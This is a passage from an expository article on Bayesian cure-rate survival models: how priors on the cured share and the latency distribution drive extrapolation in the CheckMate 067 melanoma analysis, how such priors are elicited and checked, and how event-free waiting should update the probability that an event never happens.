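- With a log-normal distribution, it was too high in every arm and fell toward its 60-month value, whether or not they linked the outcomes.
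- With an exponential distribution and linked outcomes, it was close to its 60-month value from the start, and more precise.

The team acknowledges that an analyst at 12 months could not have known which of these to believe, but they regard the third result as evidence that their model gives reliable estimates early.

That conclusion seems too strong. The analysts singled out the exponential distribution partly because it fitted the full 60-month curves well, which nobody could have known at 12 months. For the 12-month data, they also gave σ an exponential prior with a mean of about 0.02, which nearly forces the two cured shares to be equal, but they used a much looser prior for the later data. With the shares held nearly equal, the model could use the progression data to make up for the missing deaths. But in the earlier analysis of the full data, the two shares differed by roughly ten points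 in each arm, so the assumption that stabilized the early estimate was somewhat wrong.

The model also assumes the same latency distribution for susceptible patients whichever drug they received, which the analysts justify by saying the drugs work in similar ways. As a result, any lasting difference between the arms' curves must appear as a difference in cured shares, even if one drug only delays death for some patients. Two members of the team work for Bristol Myers Squibb, which makes both drugs, and an early, stable cured share would help the company's case with the agencies that decide whether to pay for them.

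The later data support a plateau of some kind, which was continuing in the published results at 7.5 years. But this is one trial, with follow-up cut off at the same two dates for all patients and every estimate made after the outcome was known, so it can only show that an early estimate may turn out right. Early estimates had a mixed record in the six cancer trials that Othus and others compared, and that record is a better guide to what usually happens.

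Such errors affect treatment decisions because health agencies need average survival over a lifetime, and much of that average comes from patients the model classifies as cured. In Lee's 2019 cost-effectiveness study of the same trial, the estimates rose by more than one quality-adjusted life-year (a year in full health) across both treatment arms when 36-month data with overall survival replaced 18-month data without it.

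### The tail of the latency distribution

The exponential and log-normal results differ because the two models have different latency distributions. In one comparison of the linked models, the average survival of uncured patients, counted up to a fixed cut-off, was 20.6 months with the exponential distribution and 6.6 months with the log-normal. If uncured patients die quickly, most of those alive after a year must be cured, but if they die slowly, many of the survivors are uncured patients who have not died yet.

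A more flexible latency distribution doesn't remove the problem. Ibrahim et al. (2001), in *Bayesian semiparametric models for survival data with a cure fraction*, proposed what Kızılaslan and Vitelli describe as a promotion-time model whose baseline event rate is constant within each of several time intervals. The model can follow the data closely in early intervals, where there are many events, but late intervals contain few or none, so something else has to determine their rates. A smoothing parameter controls how closely the right-hand tail of the distribution must follow a parametric formula. Although this parameter looks like a technical setting, Ibrahim et al. found it crucial and report that it can affect the posterior estimates.

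The 21% example shows how large the effect can be. So far F_u(τ) has had a uniform prior. If it has a general prior density g instead, the posterior becomes

posterior density of π ∝ p(π) × g(0.21/(1 − π)) / (1 − π)

The formula now includes the priors on both the cured share and the timing of events. Using the same three beta distributions for each prior gives nine combinations. The table shows the posterior mean of the cured share for each combination with unlimited patients.

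| Prior on π | F_u(τ) ~ Beta(1, 9): most events still to come | F_u(τ) uniform | F_u(τ) ~ Beta(9, 1): most events already past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 9) | 0.085 | 0.111 | 0.494 |
| Uniform | 0.205 | 0.494 | 0.760 |
| Beta(9, 1) | 0.534 | 0.725 | 0.769 |

In the middle row, where the analyst has no opinion about the cured share, the result ranges from 0.205 to 0.760 depending on the prior for F_u(τ). That range is about as wide as the one down the middle column, from 0.111 to 0.725. Someone who thinks carefully about p(π) but leaves the latency distribution to the software's defaults has therefore examined only one of two parts of the prior that affect the result by similar amounts.

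In the top right cell, two strong priors, one sceptical about cure and one favouring most events having already happened, give exactly the same posterior as two uniform priors. The factor (1 − π)⁸ from the first prior cancels the factor 1/(1 − π)⁸ from the second.

The simulations behind the CheckMate model support the same conclusion. The analysts generated data with three or ten outcomes and 10 or 100 patients, and half of the curves hadn't flattened by the cut-off. The paper gives the true cured share as 0.2, but its reported errors and its informative prior both imply a value of about 0.27. The analysts tried every combination of informative and weak priors on the cured share and the latency distribution, for a total of 32 scenarios with 1,000 simulated data sets each. The table shows the range of results for the linked model across the eight scenarios of each type.

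| Prior on the cured share | Prior on the latency distribution | Bias in the cured share | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | Informative | 0.00 | 93% to 100% |
| Informative | Weak | 0.04 to 0.12 | 35% to 96% |
| Weak | Informative | 0.00 to 0.07 | 94% to 97% |
| Weak | Weak | 0.11 to 0.20 | 17% to 44% |

An informative prior on the latency distribution helped more than an informative prior on the cured share. With an informative latency prior, the model recovered the cured share fairly well even from a weak prior centred on 0.5. Without one, it often failed, and with weak priors on both, its estimate was off by up to three quarters of the true value. Linking the outcomes reduced the bias when the latency prior was informative and the cure prior weak. When the latency prior was weak and the cure prior informative, separate models did better, with biases of 0.03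 or less.

"Weak" is a misleading label here, though. As printed, the weak prior for the shape of the Weibull latency distribution is a gamma distribution with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of about 0.3, while the true shape is 1. A shape of 10 means that nearly all susceptible people have the event within a narrow window, so a model with this prior will tend to classify anyone who is event-free after that window as cured. If the simulations used the prior as printed, the two "weak" latency rows show the effect of a narrow prior centered on the wrong shape, rather than the effect of a vague prior.

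The analysts added no further censoring because, they argued, it has a similar effect to a smaller sample. That is reasonable when patients drop out at random times, but it isn't true when a study ends early. In that case, 100 patients and unlimited patients give nearly the same answers, as the first table in this section shows.

### Are these priors arbitrary?

Two people with the same data can report cured shares of 0.11 and 0.73 simply because their priors differ. A natural objection is that such an analysis has no place in a drug approval, and that one should instead fit a standard survival formula by maximum likelihood, so that the estimate doesn't depend on a prior.

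But the formula is itself an assumption about the same missing information. In the 21% example, an exponential latency distribution with a cured share of 0.50 and a Weibull distribution with a cured share of 0.16 fitted almost equally well. Choosing the exponential fixes F_u(τ) at 0.42, which in Bayesian terms is a prior with all of its mass at that point. This is a stronger prior than any in the table of nine combinations. In CheckMate 067, nobody chose the exponential or log-normal distribution to express a view about cure, but at 12 months one underestimated the cured share in every arm and the other overestimated it in every arm.

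The formula can be tested against the observed part of the curve, which a bad formula will fit badly. This is a good defence of the formula when follow-up is long. The eye data, for instance, show a clear plateau, and a model without a cured group gave 8% of eyes still without good eyesight at 48 months, against 18% for a model with one. The defence is much weaker when follow-up is short, because a formula can pass every check up to τ and still be wrong after it.

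However, none of this makes a particular prior a good one. In Pitt and Goudie's simulations with 40 patients, the confident wrong prior produced 95% intervals that never contained the true cured share, while the vague prior's intervals contained it 86% of the time. Replacing an unexamined formula with an unexamined narrow prior gains nothing. A formula may also have better support than a prior, for example if it has described the same disease well in thousands of earlier patients with long follow-up.

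A practical advantage of a prior on the cured share is that other people can argue with it. A doctor can say whether it is plausible that between 27% and 68% of patients on ipilimumab are long-term survivors, but few doctors could say whether a Weibull shape should be 0.91 or 1. A reader who disagrees can also correct the result without the original data, by multiplying the published posterior by the ratio of the new prior to the old one and rescaling. For example, multiplying by (1 − π)⁸ replaces the uniform prior with the sceptic's Beta(1, 9) and lowers the posterior mean from 0.49 to 0.11. This works as long as the published posterior gives some probability to every value the reader considers possible, which may not be true if the prior was very narrow or a formula fixed F_u(τ).

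## How should a prior on the cured share be chosen and checked?

A prior on the cured share can draw on earlier patients, other outcomes in the same trial, or the judgement of people who know the disease. The analyst has to turn that information into a probability distribution and check that the distribution expresses it correctly, and both steps are easy to get wrong.

### Starting from a range for the cured share

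The simplest choice is a Beta(a, b) prior on π. It has the same form as the likelihood from patients whose cure status is known, so one can read a + b as a number of patients and a as the number cured. Suppose a doctor expects 30% of patients to be cured and would be surprised by a share below 13% or above 51%. Beta(6, 14) has that mean and 95% range, and it carries as much information as 20 patients whose cure status is known, 6 of them cured. If that seems like more evidence than the doctor has, the range is too narrow.

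A Beta prior is awkward once the cured share depends on covariates, because the regression needs priors for its coefficients. The usual alternative is a normal prior on the scale of the regression. Lambert and Bremhorst give a recipe for the promotion-time model, where the intercept β0 is log(−log π) for a patient whose covariates are all zero. Subtracting the average from each continuous covariate makes that a typical patient. The analyst then asks for a range that contains the typical patient's cured share with 95% probability. Their example is 1% to 30%, which converts as follows:

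- A share of 30% gives log(−log 0.30) = log(1.204) = 0.186.
- A share of 1% gives log(−log 0.01) = log(4.605) = 1.527.
- The midpoint, 0.856, is the prior mean.
- Half the distance between the ends is 0.671, and dividing it by 1.96 gives a standard deviation of 0.342.

Lambert and Bremhorst report a mean of 0.86, which matches, but their standard deviation of 0.335 is slightly too small because it comes from dividing by 2 instead of the 1.96 in their formula. The error is harmless, since their prior puts 95.5% of its probability in the intended range instead of 95%.

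The centre of the prior matters more. The median cured share is 9%, well below the middle of the range, and the same steps on the logit scale give 6%. If the analyst asks the doctor only for a range, the prior's median depends on the link function. It is safer to ask for a best guess too, but if the answer is 15%, a normal prior on either scale can't match all of the doctor's answers.

A careful prior on the typical patient's cured share also does little to constrain the share for other patients. In Lambert and Bremhorst's simulations, a covariate that affects both the number of cells and their speed has coefficients β and γ. The priors on ψ = (β + γ)/2 and dψ = (β − γ)/2 are each normal with mean zero and standard deviation 1.5. For a patient one standard deviation above average on that covariate, the prior puts 38% probability on a cured share below 1% and 38% on one above 30%. Lambert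 and Bremhorst meant these priors only to exclude completely unrealistic values, and in practice they advise eliciting the coefficients as carefully as the intercept.

They suggest using the early hazard ratio for this. While few events have happened, exp(2ψ) is roughly the factor by which one unit of the covariate multiplies the event rate. With a standard deviation of 1.5 for ψ, the 95% range for that factor runs from 1/358 to 358. Few medical covariates have effects anywhere near that large. A range from 1/5 to 5 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.41. If dψ has the same prior, there is a 68% prior probability that the cure probability for the patient above is between 1% and 30%.

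### Earlier trials and related outcomes

An earlier trial can supply a prior based on data from real patients. If its estimate of logit π is approximately normal with standard error s, a power prior with exponent a0 is approximately normal with standard deviation s/√a0. Giving the earlier trial a quarter of its full weight (a0 = 1/4) therefore doubles the standard deviation. The hard part is judging how similar the two trials are in their patients, treatments and definitions of the event. The earlier trial must also have had long follow-up. If it ended early, its likelihood is nearly flat in π, and raising it to the power a0 leaves it nearly flat.

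Another source is a second outcome in the same trial, as in the linked model of *A Bayesian Hierarchical Mixture Cure Modelling Framework to Utilize Multiple Survival Datasets*. There the prior on σ, the spread between the two outcomes' cured shares on the logit scale, sets the amount of borrowing. For the 12-month data, the analysts fixed the rate ρ of its exponential prior by naming a threshold σ0 and the probability α of exceeding it:

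ρ = −log(α)/σ0

With σ0 = 0.08 and α = 0.01 this gives 57.6, and they used 55. When about half of patients are cured, a σ of 0.08 is a spread of only two percentage points.

The later data from the same trial don't fit such a strong assumption. For ipilimumab, the midpoints of the separate 60-month estimates for the two outcomes are 0.77 apart on the logit scale. A gap that large would be unusual if σ were below 0.2, but the earlier prior gives σ only about a 1 in 60,000 chance of exceeding 0.2. The prior for the later data, a half-normal distribution with scale 2.5, allows almost no borrowing. An exponential prior with rate 6, which gives σ a 5% chance of exceeding 0.5, would have been a reasonable compromise.

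Borrowing information between treatments needs more caution. Pulling the cured shares of two arms toward a common value also pulls their difference toward zero, and that difference is usually what the trial is designed to measure. The melanoma analysis did not link the arms' cured shares.

### Asking about survival instead of cure

Doctors see patients at five and ten years but never at infinity, so a question about the share who will never relapse asks for something outside their experience. The idea of a cured group may not even be the right description. Jackson (2023), in *survextrap*, points out that the mixture cure model gives the same survival curve as a population in which everybody has the same falling hazard:

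h(t) = f_u(t) / [π/(1 − π) + S_u(t)]

Survival data cannot distinguish between the two descriptions. A question about survival at a given date means the same thing under both, and researchers can eventually check the answer.

The R package survextrap accepts such judgements as if they were data. Each piece of outside information has the form "out of n people alive at time u, r were still alive at time v". If an expert's belief about the probability of surviving from u to v follows a Beta(a, b) distribution, the package treats it as r = a survivors out of n = a + b people. The likelihood then includes these artificial people alongside the real ones.

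Jackson applies this to a trial of the drug cetuximab, added to radiotherapy, for head and neck cancer. The patients had a median age of 57, and follow-up lasted five years. A registry supplied yearly survival from year 5 to year 25 after diagnosis. For later years, Jackson expresses "cure" as the judgement that by year 40 the patients' mortality will be similar to that of the general population. The matched population's chance of surviving one more year at that point is about 0.72, because those still alive would be in their nineties. Jackson therefore gives the patients' chance of surviving that one year a Beta(724, 276) distribution, equivalent to 724 survivors out of 1,000 people alive at the start of the year.

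The notional number of people sets the strength of the prior. With 1,000 people, the 95% range for the yearly survival probability is 0.70 to 0.75. With 100 people and the same centre, it is 0.63 to 0.80. The standard deviation is

√[p(1 − p)/(n + 1)]

so a range half as wide needs about four times as many people. The calculation also works backwards. An expert who says 0.65 to 0.80 has a standard deviation of about 0.038, which corresponds to about 135 people. Working backwards is the better order, because 1,000 is a round number with no evidence behind it, and the model gives those invented people the same weight as 1,000 patients in the registry.

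Jackson reports how much each source of information changes the control group's average survival, counting only the years up to a fixed horizon.

| Information beyond the trial's five years | Horizon | Mean survival in years (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None, hazard free to change | 20 years | 5.11 (3.77 to 7.14) |
| None, hazard assumed constant | 20 years | 5.12 (4.01 to 6.71) |
| Registry | 20 years | 5.76 (5.04 to 6.57) |
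| Registry | 40 years | 6.20 (5.35 to 7.12) |
| Registry and general population | 40 years | 6.22 (5.36 to 7.13) |
| The same, with a mixture cure model | 40 years | 6.27 (5.39 to 7.22) |
| The same, with the year-40 judgement | 40 years | 6.26 (5.37 to 7.17) |

Using the registry more than halves the width of the 20-year interval. The last three rows are nearly identical because few patients survive beyond 20 years, so the judgement about year 40 has little effect here. It would matter much more for young patients with a good prognosis.

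In the 21% example, the exponential and Weibull curves nearly coincide up to τ, but an expert's judgement about a later date could separate them. Of 100 people who are event-free at τ, about 67 would still be event-free at 5τ under the exponential and about 51 under the Weibull. If an expert answered 51 and was as confident as if they had followed 100 such people, the standard deviation would be about 5, which would effectively rule out the exponential.

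### Eliciting the cured share and the waiting times together

Short follow-up identifies only the product q = (1 − π)F_u(τ), the share of people who have the event by τ, so the prior on F_u(τ) matters as much as the prior on π. Two priors that each look reasonable can together imply an unreasonable prior on q. If π and F_u(τ) have independent uniform priors, q has density −ln q, which gives a 20% chance that q is below 5% and a 54% chance that it is below 21%. A doctor who expects many early relapses would reject these figures but would probably not object to either uniform prior.

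One remedy is for the analyst to ask what fraction of the patients who eventually relapse will do so by τ, first supposing that 20% of all patients are cured and then supposing that 60% are. If the two answers differ, the priors on π and F_u(τ) should not be independent.

Another is to ask for survival at two dates and work out the cured share. With an exponential latency distribution, survival at times t and 2t gives

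π = [S(2t) − S(t)²] / [1 + S(2t) − 2S(t)]

Suppose a doctor expects 50% of patients to be relapse-free at five years and 40% at ten. The formula gives a cured share, π, of 0.375. If the ten-year answer is 35%, it gives 0.29, and if it is 30%, 0.17. Few people can confidently tell a ten-year survival of 40% from one of 35%, yet the difference moves π by nearly nine percentage points. The result also depends on the exponential assumption, as it does in a trial. Questions about survival are easier to answer than questions about cure, but a doctor's uncertainty about ten-year survival grows when converted into uncertainty about π.

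### Drawing survival curves from the prior

A prior predictive check shows what all the priors imply together. Before looking at the trial's data, the analyst draws one value of every parameter from its prior, computes the survival curve, and repeats this a thousand times. If many of the curves are absurd, such as everyone relapsing within a week or nobody relapsing for a century, at least one prior needs changing. An expert can judge the curves without knowing what the Weibull shape parameter means.

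Jackson uses simulation in this way to set the prior on a smoothing parameter in the survextrap package. The parameter controls how much the hazard can vary over time, but its values have no obvious meaning. Jackson simulates hazard curves from the prior and computes the ratio of each curve's 90th percentile to its 10th. For the cetuximab trial, he tuned the prior until the expected ratio was 2, with a 95% range from 1 to 16. He set the prior on the overall level of the hazard to give a mean survival of 25 years, with a range from 5 to 100. The package's default for that level is a normal prior on the log hazard with standard deviation 20, whose 95% range covers 34 powers of ten.

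The same check shows a problem with the wide default prior on the coefficients in the program by Papastamoulis and Milienos. In the promotion-time version of their model, with no covariates, the prior gives a 44% chance to a cured share below 1% and a 32% chance to one above 99%, leaving only about 24% for everything in between.

### Variance or standard deviation?

Simulating from a prior can also reveal notation errors. The melanoma analysis gives logit π for each treatment the prior Normal(−0.1, 0.2) and reports that π then has about a 10% chance of exceeding 0.6 and a 1% chance of exceeding 0.7. The second number in a normal distribution can be the variance or the standard deviation, depending on the author. The paper doesn't state which it uses here, but the tail probabilities help distinguish them.

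π exceeds 0.6 when logit π exceeds 0.405, which is 0.505 above the mean. If 0.2 is the standard deviation, that distance is 2.5 standard deviations, and the probability that π exceeds 0.6 is 0.6%. If 0.2 is the variance, the standard deviation is 0.447, the distance is 1.13 standard deviations, and the probability is 13%. The table applies the same test to two other priors in the paper.

| Prior as printed | Description in the paper | If a standard deviation | If a variance |
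|---|---|---|---|
| Normal(−0.1, 0.2) on logit π | About 10% above 0.6, 1% above 0.7 | 0.6%, 0.0001% | 13%, 1.7% |
| Normal(0, 0.7) on logit π | 95% between 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.20 to 0.80 | 0.16 to 0.84 |
| Normal(−3, 0.5) on the log event rate | Survival at 30 months from 0.01 to 0.58 | 0.02 to 0.57 | 0.003 to 0.69 |

The first description fits a variance, and the other two fit a standard deviation. (The paper calls the range in the last row an interquartile range, but it matches the 95% range of an exponential model. The interquartile range would be 0.12 to 0.34.)

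So if the stated probabilities are right, 0.2 is most likely a variance, although a standard deviation of 0.4 would match them even better. The posterior also suggests a wide prior. The reported range for the common cured share with ipilimumab goes down to about 0.1, which is more than ten standard deviations below the prior mean if 0.2 is the standard deviation and nearly five if it is the variance. Checking the analysts' published code is the only way to confirm what they ran.

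If 0.2 is a variance, the 95% range for the cured share is 27% to 68%, and the prior carries as much information as about 20 patients with known cure status. If it is a standard deviation, the range is 38% to 57%, and the prior is equivalent to about 100 such patients. The analysts used the program Stan, whose normal distribution takes a standard deviation. Anyone who copies the printed numbers into Stan will get the narrower prior, which contradicts the paper's description.

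### Getting the computation right

A good prior is of little use if the sampler doesn't explore the posterior, which can be difficult in a cure model because the posterior can have several peaks, or modes. In *Bayesian inference and cure rate modeling for event history data*, Papastamoulis and Milienos (2023) simulated data on 500 patients from a family of models that includes the mixture and promotion-time models. They started four ordinary chains from random points, and two got stuck around a minor peak.

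Their solution is parallel tempering, which runs several chains side by side. Each chain samples from the posterior raised to a power between 0 and 1, and lower powers make it flatter. If the valley between two peaks is a million times lower than the peaks, raising the posterior to the power 0.1 makes the valley only four times lower. The flattened chains cross these valleys easily, and occasionally two chains swap positions, which lets the chain for the true posterior move between peaks. Only samples from that chain are used for the results. With 16 chains, four separate runs gave essentially the same answer.

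Papastamoulis and Milienos summarise the posterior by its highest point because, when a distribution has two peaks, its mean can fall between them and describe neither. But the highest point leaves out the other peak. If one peak means that few patients are cured and relapses are slow, and the other that many are cured and relapses are fast, a reader needs the probability of each.

Strong correlation between parameters is a second difficulty. When follow-up is short, the data give a precise estimate of the sum of a covariate's two effects in the promotion-time model, β + γ, but little information about their difference. The posterior is then a long, narrow ridge. If the posterior standard deviation is 0.05 for ψ, half the sum, and 0.5 for dψ, half the difference, the correlation between β and γ is −0.98. A sampler that changes β alone can take only tiny steps without leaving the ridge. Lambert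 and Bremhorst therefore sample ψ and dψ, which makes the ridge parallel to one of the axes. This adds no information about the difference, but it makes the sampler much faster. It need not change the prior either, since independent normal priors with standard deviation 1.5 on ψ and dψ are the same as independent normal priors with standard deviation 2.12 on β and γ. A similar approach in the mixture model is to sample π and the event-free share at τ.

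Most analysts now choose between specialised packages and general tools such as Stan. The R package bayesCureRateModel, by Papastamoulis and Milienos, has built-in tempering and offers several distributions for the promotion times. It also lists the censored people it classifies as cured. It ranks them by posterior probability of cure and extends the list for as long as the average probability of a mistake stays below a chosen level. In data on 1,500 first marriages, 1,018 had not ended in divorce when observation stopped, and the package classified 127 of these as cured at a 10% error level. With short follow-up, the list depends on the prior as much as the estimate of π does.

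Stan gives more freedom in choosing models and priors. Jackson and the melanoma analysts both used it, and Kızılaslan and Vitelli wrote four Stan versions of their models to compare with their own sampler. Papastamoulis and Milienos object that it can settle in a minor peak of the posterior, which is a good reason to start several chains far apart. They also object that it doesn't allow discrete unknowns, such as cure indicators. This isn't a serious problem, because the likelihood factor π + (1 − π)S_u(t) already sums over cured and uncured, and the analyst can compute each person's probability of cure afterwards from every draw.

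### What to report

A report should show the prior next to the posterior, preferably for π, the waiting times, and survival at a date that matters for the decision. If the two are nearly the same, the data have added little. The report should also state whether each normal prior is specified by its variance or its standard deviation, and give at least one tail probability so that readers can check.

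Analysts should next report results under several priors, and they should also vary assumptions other than the cured share. In the cetuximab trial, adding a cure assumption changed the control group's mean survival by 0.05 years. The assumption about how long the drug keeps working after the trial mattered more, and varying only the prior on π would have missed this. The estimated gain in mean survival over 20 years was 1.08 years if the effect lasts, 1.02 if it fades gradually until year 20, and 0.81 if it disappears between years 5 and 6. All three intervals included zero.

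The most useful number for a decision-maker is the prior at which the decision would change. Suppose a health agency will pay for a treatment if the expected cured share is at least 0.40, and the only data are those from the 21% example, with unlimited patients.

| Prior on π (mean) | Prior on F_u(τ) (mean) | Posterior mean of π |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform (0.50) | Uniform (0.50) | 0.494 |
| Beta(1, 2) (0.33) | Uniform (0.50) | 0.395 |
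| Uniform (0.50) | Beta(1, 2) (0.33) | 0.400 |
| Beta(1, 1.5) (0.40) | Beta(1, 1.5) (0.40) | 0.395 |

With uniform priors the agency pays. It stops paying if the prior mean of π falls below about 0.34, if the prior mean of F_u(τ) falls below about a third, or if both means are lowered to 0.40. The committee can discuss whether it is reasonable to expect only a third of the eventual relapses to have happened by τ, a question doctors can answer at least roughly.

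If informed people hold priors on both sides of that line, more argument about the prior is unlikely to settle the matter, and longer follow-up may be worth its cost. Jackson notes that one could in principle use the posterior from survextrap to estimate the value of such follow-up, although the details have not yet been worked out for the package. The melanoma analysts also describe the choice of when to end a trial as a trade-off between a more reliable extrapolation and the cost and delay of waiting.

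## What does waiting reveal when there is only one possible event?

A health agency can improve its estimate of a cured share by paying for more patients or longer follow-up. But some waits involve only one case, such as the wait for a particular bus that may have stopped running for the night. Without a population, there is no cured share to estimate, only the never-probability p, which is one person's probability that the event will never happen.

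The mixture model needs little change for a single event. The probability that the event has not happened by time t is p + (1 − p)S_u(t), where S_u(t) is now the person's probability that the event happens after t, given that it happens at all.

One could still treat π as an unknown share among similar events and give it a prior. For one event, only the mean of that prior matters, as long as beliefs about π and about the timing are independent. The likelihood of a single event-free case, π + (1 − π)S_u(t), is linear in π, so its average over any prior equals its value at the prior's mean. A uniform prior on π, a prior split evenly between 0 and 1, and certainty that π is 0.5 are therefore all equivalent to p = 0.5. The spread of the prior would matter only for predicting further events of the same kind.

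### The update

Bayes' theorem gives the never-probability after an event-free wait of length t:

p / [p + (1 − p)S_u(t)]

This is the earlier formula for a censored patient's probability of being cured, with p in place of π. It is simpler in terms of odds, because an event-free wait of length t multiplies the odds of "never" against "some day" by 1/S_u(t). Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys introduced this odds form of Bayes' theorem in 1921 (Etz and Wagenmakers, 2015, *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test*). The table shows the result for three starting values.

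| Never-probability at the start | S_u(t) = 0.8 | S_u(t) = 0.5 | S_u(t) = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.91 |

Waiting is weak evidence that the event will never happen until most of the plausible waiting times have passed. For the probability that it will never happen to rise from 10% to 50%, the odds must rise from 1:9 to 1:1, so S_u(t) must be 1/9, meaning that someone who will eventually have the event had an 8/9 chance of having it by now. Out of 100 people with this 10% prior, on average 10 will never have the event, 80 have already had it, and 10 will have it later. Half of the 20 still waiting will therefore never have it.

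We can use this formula to check people who say that a long wait has changed their minds. Their new probability that the event never happens should be the old one divided by the probability they used to give to nothing having happened by now. Going from 10% to 50% requires an earlier forecast of 80% that the event would have happened by now. If that forecast was only 30%, the probability that the event never happens should rise from 10% to 0.10/0.70, or about 14%.

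A long wait is also evidence that the event is slow. Suppose that p is 0.10 and the remaining 0.90 is split equally between a fast process, for which S_u(t) is 0.1, and a slow one, for which it is 0.8. After the wait, the probabilities are 0.20 that the event never happens, 0.09 for the fast process, and 0.71 for the slow one. Most of the probability lost by the fast process goes to the slow one, because the slow process started at 0.45 and "never" started at only 0.10.

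### Searching a desk

Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, studied how well people make this kind of update. In their main problem, an assistant puts a letter in one of eight equally likely desk drawers 80% of the time and leaves it somewhere else the other 20%. Someone searches the drawers one by one without finding it.

The never-probability here is 0.20, the chance that the letter isn't in the desk. If it is in the desk, the chance of missing it in the first n drawers is (8 − n)/8. After n empty drawers, the formula gives a probability of (8 − n)/(10 − n) that the letter is in the desk. Cut the Knot's *Diminishing Hopes* gives the same answer. Dividing by the 8 − n drawers left gives a probability of 1/(10 − n) that the letter is in the next drawer.

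| Drawers searched | Letter is in the desk | Letter is in the next drawer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 7 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The probability of finding the letter at all falls while the probability of finding it in the next drawer rises. So a person can consistently become more doubtful that an event will ever happen and also think it more likely to happen soon.

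The chance of finding the letter on the next try doesn't always rise. Falk and colleagues also consider an absent-minded professor who forgets which drawers she has searched and picks one at random each time. After seven failures, the probability that the letter is in the desk is still 0.61, but the chance of finding it on the next try has fallen from 0.10 to 0.08. Her search is like an exponential latency distribution, because if the letter is in the desk, she has the same chance of finding it on every try. The orderly search is like a deadline, because if the letter is in the desk, it must turn up by the eighth drawer.

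### What people get wrong

Falk and colleagues gave versions of the desk problem, and a matching problem about a late-night bus, to 61 psychology undergraduates and high-school seniors in Massachusetts. Nobody gave a correct set of numbers. Some 35 people correctly judged that the long-run probability falls, 27 correctly judged that the short-run probability rises, and 12 got both right.

In about two thirds of the answers, people held constant a probability that should change. Some kept the 80% fixed however many drawers were empty. One wrote that the probability "is 80%, and that's it!" Others kept each drawer at 10%, so every empty drawer removed ten points and left 10% after seven drawers. The correct figure after seven is 33%, so the first group's answer is too high and the second group's is too low. The never-probability should rise from 0.20 to 0.67, but it stays at 0.20 for the first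 group and reaches 0.90 for the second.

Falk and colleagues suggest that many people treated the probability as a fixed property of the desk, like its colour, instead of a description of what the searcher knows. All the participants had taken some kind of introductory statistics course, and some may have over-applied its warning against the gambler's fallacy. Coin tosses are independent, so a run of tails doesn't help predict the next toss, but finding a drawer empty is evidence about where the letter is.

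Rewording the problem helped. In the new version, the letter was certain to be in one of ten equally likely drawers, two of them locked. The mathematics is the same, but people could now count the drawers that remained. Of 54 people, 18 answered correctly, and in a second group of 109, 48 got the long-run question right and 73 the short-run one. Yet none of these 163 people then solved the bus problem. Falk and colleagues argue that this is because the same trick works for the bus only if one imagines that it is certain to come by 12:20 but that the passengers will give up at midnight, so that a bus that never comes is replaced by one that comes too late for them.

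Teigen and Keren (2007) tested a problem that matches the step from 10% to 50%. A bus leaves early on 10% of days and runs more than ten minutes late on another 10%. Fred arrives on time and waits ten minutes without seeing it. The bus either left early or is running late, and these are equally likely, so his chance of catching it is 50%, but most people answered 10% or 90%.

The participants in these studies were students, and the problems were invented, with every number supplied. Someone waiting for a real one-off event must also decide what S_u(t) is, and may be tempted to settle it with a vague prior.

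### Flat priors with no events

A flat prior on logit π gives no proper posterior here, because the integral diverges at both π = 0 and π = 1, as it does for a trial in which nobody has relapsed yet. In a trial, a later relapse would make the integral converge at π = 1. Here only the event itself could do that, and it would also settle whether the event ever happens. The promotion-time model doesn't help, since without an event its likelihood also approaches 1 as θ goes to zero.

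Cutting the flat prior off at finite limits makes it proper, but the limits then determine p, because only the prior's mean matters. A prior that is flat for logit π between −100 and 100 has a mean of 0.5. The mean is about 0.33 for limits of −200 and 100, and about 0.9 for limits of −100 and 900.

The latency distribution raises a similar problem. Suppose that p is 0.10 and that the waiting time, if the event happens, is between one year and some maximum, and is equally likely to fall in any tenfold range within those limits. The table shows the results after 50 years without the event.

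| Longest possible wait | S_u(50 years) | Never-probability after 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| 1,000 years | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| 1 million years | 0.72 | 0.13 |
| 1 trillion years | 0.86 | 0.11 |
| 10¹⁰⁰ years | 0.98 | 0.10 |

As the prior spreads over longer times, S_u(t) approaches 1 for any fixed t, and waiting changes the probability that the event never happens less and less. Before any waiting, a prior like the one in the last row puts about 95% of the total probability on the event not happening within a million years, even though it may look uninformative.

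Spreading the prior toward shorter waits has the opposite effect. If the longest possible wait stays at 100 years and the shortest shrinks toward zero, S_u(t) goes to zero and the never-probability goes to 1, even after one day without the event. If the prior spreads in both directions at the same rate, S_u(t) goes to one half and the never-probability goes to 0.18, however long we have waited. So three priors that all seem to express ignorance about timing give never-probabilities of 0.10, 0.18 and 1.

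### The Jeffreys–Lindley paradox

Statisticians know a close relative of this problem from testing whether some quantity is exactly zero. The analyst gives some prior probability to zero and spreads the rest over other values, using a normal distribution whose variance is n times that of the measurement. If the measurement is z standard errors from zero, the data multiply the odds in favour of zero by

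√(1 + n) × exp(−nz² / [2(1 + n)])

This multiplier is the Bayes factor. In the waiting problem, the Bayes factor for "never" is 1/S_u(t). Most scientists would count a measurement three standard errors from zero as good evidence of an effect. With n = 1, such a measurement shifts the odds by about 7 to 1 against zero. With n equal to one million, the same measurement shifts them by 11 to 1 in favour of zero. As n grows without limit, the Bayes factor eventually favours zero whatever the data.

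People call this the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox, or Bartlett's paradox when the emphasis is on the width of the prior. Robert (2013), in *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox*, argues that it isn't paradoxical. As the prior widens, the share of its mass on values compatible with the data shrinks toward zero, so the hypothesis of a nonzero value predicts the data worse and worse. He takes this as a reason not to use improper priors when testing an exact value. According to *Analogy making as the basis of statistical inference* (2025), the result looks paradoxical only to someone who believes a diffuse prior adequately represents a lack of knowledge.

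The same reasoning explains the three answers above. We know only that the event has not happened by time t, which is compatible with any longer wait. Stretching the prior toward long waits moves its mass to waits longer than t, so "some day" predicts the data as well as "never" does. If the prior is instead stretched toward short waits, its mass moves to waits that the data exclude, as in Bartlett's case, and "never" is automatically favored.

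### Laplace's rule leaves no room for never

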